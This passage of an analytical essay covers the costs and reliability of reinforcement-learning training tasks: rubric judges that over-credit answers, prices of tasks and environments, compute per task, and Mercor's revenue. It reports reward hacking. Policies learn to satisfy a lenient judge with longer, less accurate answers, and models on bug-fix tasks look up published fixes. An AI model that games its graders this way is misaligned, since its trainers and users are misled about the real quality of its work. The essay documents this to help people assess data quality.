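The weights mattered less than the choice of criteria. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria reduced it to 34.9. Using the same general criteria for every question also worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

### Judges that give too much credit

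GPT-4o-mini was the judge in those experiments. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) later tested what a policy learns from this judge, comparing its verdicts with those of three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On answers from an untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10 per cent of all criteria in medicine and 20 per cent in science. A larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, wrongly credited about 5 and 6 per cent.

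They then trained one policy with each judge in each subject. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the policy's judge newly marked as satisfied, and counted how many of those judgments all three stronger models rejected.

| Judge during training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

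By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of what the policy was learning to do for reward was not an improvement according to the stronger judges. The policy's score on HealthBench peaked after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, the score kept rising until the end of training.

The most common mistake, which made up a third of more than 53,000 cases, was to credit a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. The calculation criterion in the bicarbonate rubric has two requirements. An expert can avoid some of these mistakes by splitting such criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes using a program to check content that it can extract and compare with a known value. A dose would suit this kind of check.

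A better judge does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy when Mahmoud and colleagues asked them to apply the rubrics, but preferred the original model when judging without them. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria gave credit for including something, so longer answers with more claims scored well even if some of the claims were wrong.

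*Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller experiment using 402 prompts, each with an average of 7.4 criteria checked by experts. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data, then fell. The answers became shorter, so rubrics do not always encourage padding. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and some factual criteria remained unmet.

### What tasks and environments cost

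Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed. Prices for environments vary more, depending mainly on how closely the environment copies the real product.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| Rare, very complex software task | $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
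| Contract with one supplier | $300,000 to over $1 million, often per quarter |

One environment can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500, which may be more than the task itself costs. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. These prices come from a small number of people, many of whom sell environments. However, two founders independently gave the same figure for exclusivity, and a researcher at a laboratory confirmed the price range for tasks.

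The interviewees' main worry about quality was reward hacking. A model asked to fix a bug may search for a published solution or look at a later version of the project that contains the fix. Suppliers have to test a grader many times to find such shortcuts. Buggy copies of websites are another common problem, and one researcher considered many of the environments on sale useless for this reason.

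Tasks also have to be difficult but not impossible. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. At a 2 per cent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73 per cent in a group of 64 attempts but only 15 per cent in a group of eight. If a model never succeeds, the buyer can't tell whether the task is hard or broken unless it pays a second expert to solve the task without seeing the answer. A laboratory might retire a task as too easy once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

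Suppliers said finding experts was easier than managing them. Contractors may have a language model write their tasks, so someone has to check whether they did. One founder said this kind of quality control was what limited the company's revenue.

### Compute for each task

An unreliable task also wastes the computing time used to train a model on it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate this computing cost at $2,400 per task. They run Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, so they benefit if laboratories accept their argument for buying expensive ones.

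Their estimate starts with the length of an attempt. In August 2025 they put it at about 100,000 tokens for the most advanced tasks and expected it to grow fivefold within a year, to 500,000. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts, one training run costs

500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Using the task in five runs, some for research and some for the finished model, brings the total to $2,400.

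The number of attempts is doubtful. Erdil and colleagues attribute the 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reported 16 attempts per question for R1-Zero, and 64 matches the figure for its older DeepSeekMath. The price is also debatable because it includes the seller's profit. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* in Tom's Hardware, serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

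| Assumptions | Compute per run | Compute over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's forecast | $480 | $2,400 |
| Attempts of 100,000 tokens, as in August 2025 | $96 | $480 |
| 16 attempts instead of 64 | $120 | $600 |
| Tokens at 15 per cent of the selling price | $72 | $360 |

Erdil and colleagues defend using the selling price because it is what the developer gives up by not selling the computing time. That is reasonable for a company with more demand than it can serve, as Anthropic says it has, but the lower figure is more realistic for a company with idle chips.

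Erdil and colleagues conclude that laboratories should pay a few thousand dollars per task, because compute costs so much more than the tasks that saving money on them makes little sense. The strength of this argument depends on how much the extra money improves quality. Suppose 30 per cent of $200 tasks are useless, but only 5 per cent of $1,000 tasks are. With $2,400 of compute for each task, the total cost per useful task is about $3,700 for the cheap kind and $3,600 for the expensive kind. With $600 of compute, the cheap kind costs less, at about $1,100 compared with $1,700. Erdil and colleagues give no failure rates. They predicted that prices would reach a few thousand dollars within about a year, but the people Barber and Denain interviewed said most tasks still cost $2,000 or less.

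### Spreading the cost over many attempts

A $1,000 task that a model attempts 64 times in each of five runs provides 320 graded attempts, at about $3 each.

| Price of the task | Per graded attempt, one run | Per graded attempt, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3.13 | $0.63 |
| $1,000 | $15.63 | $3.13 |
| $2,000 | $31.25 | $6.25 |
| $20,000 | $312.50 | $62.50 |

Mechanize estimates that each attempt also uses $7.50 of compute. A rubric adds the cost of running the judge. If an expert graded each attempt instead, taking 15 minutes at $100 an hour, the 320 grades would cost $8,000.

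A graded attempt at $3 still costs more than many preference labels, but it can involve hours of simulated work rather than a choice between two answers. The saving also depends on the task staying useful. Once a model solves the task every time, it learns nothing from another 64 attempts, although a laboratory can reuse the task to train a new model.

### The experts and their employers

Alice Chiao, a doctor who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, is one of the people writing rubrics. She bases her questions on cases from her own practice, wording some as a patient would and others as a doctor would, Gold reports in *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (CNN, February 2026). Experts in her field agree on a rubric and use it to grade the model's answers.

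Chiao works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Its experts earn up to hundreds of dollars an hour, and at the time it was paying them more than $1 million a day in total. Mercor also hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humour magazine, to write rubrics for jokes, but had trouble because people find different things funny. Writing rubrics for comedy may require different experts for each audience.

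Mercor's customers paid it $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that about 91 per cent came from developers of large AI models. A Chinese summary of that report, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* by 茄子 (2026), adds that about two thirds of revenue goes to contractors. That would be roughly $410 million in six months, or $2.3 million a day, about twice the minimum CNN reported in February.

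If a supplier of tasks pays out the same share, a $1,000 task buys less than seven hours of work at $100 an hour. Those hours cover writing the task, building the grader, checking for shortcuts and perhaps having a second expert attempt the task, which helps explain why quality is hard to maintain at these prices.

Mercor kept growing in the autumn. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that its revenue had reached an annual rate of $3 billion by the end of October 2026. In November, Mercor raised money at a valuation of $20 billion and said it had more than five million experts in its network (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). It had also bought Deeptune, which builds copies of business software for training AI. But Mercor still depends on a few large customers. Meta suspended its work with the company after a security breach in March and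 had not resumed it by July.

### Whether human data costs more than compute

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as compute in 2024. Barber and Denain conclude that compute costs far more than environments. They compare the $1 billion that Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026.

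Most of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as compute. Zhu and Kang count only the final training runs of leading models released in 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. They leave out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models, which are all part of research compute. For labelling, they count the whole revenue of companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, including revenue from data that customers bought for experiments and other models. A fair comparison would either count only the labels that went into the final runs or include all research compute.

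| Spending on human data or tasks | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of major labelling companies, 2024 | Final training runs of leading models | 3.1 |
| Scale AI's revenue, 2024 ($870 million) | OpenAI's research and development, 2024 ($7.81 billion) | 0.11 |
| Anthropic's possible environment budget ($1 billion a year) | OpenAI's expected research compute, 2026 ($19 billion) | 0.05 |
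| Mercor's revenue from model developers, first half of 2026 (about $560 million) | Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use in the same period (at least $5.93 billion) | At most 0.09 |

The OpenAI figure for 2024 comes from Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, and includes salaries as well as compute. None of the last three rows covers all human data. But the last row compares what all model developers together paid Mercor with what a single developer spent on compute, and the compute spending is still more than ten times as large. To reverse that, payments to other suppliers would have to total more than nine times the payments to Mercor.

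Anthropic's accounts for 2025 also limit how much it could have spent on human data. Compute and infrastructure took $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The remaining $5.32 billion covered salaries, marketing, human data and everything else, so human data must have cost less than compute and infrastructure. Some of that compute served customers, but if half of the $7.33 billion went to research, human data would still have needed about 70 per cent of the remaining budget to match it.

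Zhu and Kang also give two examples of single models, for which they assume that each training example cost $100.

| | MiniMax-M1 | SkyRL-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 140,000 | 600 |
| Reported compute | $500,000 | $360 |
| Data at $100 per example | $14 million | $60,000 |
| Data cost divided by compute cost | 28 | 167 |
| Price at which data and compute cost the same | $3.57 | $0.60 |

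They correctly point out that data would still cost more than compute at $10 per example, but nobody reported paying either figure. MiniMax described its examples as carefully selected, and selecting a problem that already has an answer can cost far less than having an expert write one. *DAPO*, for instance, collected about 17,000 existing problems. But $100 is too low for a task written to order, since even the cheap ones cost about $200.

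The amount of compute used per example matters as much as the example's price. MiniMax-M1 used less than $4 of compute per example, while Mechanize forecasts $480 per task in each run. At that rate, a $100 example costs about a fifth as much as the compute for one run. A $1,000 task costs slightly more than the compute for two runs, but less than the compute for three.
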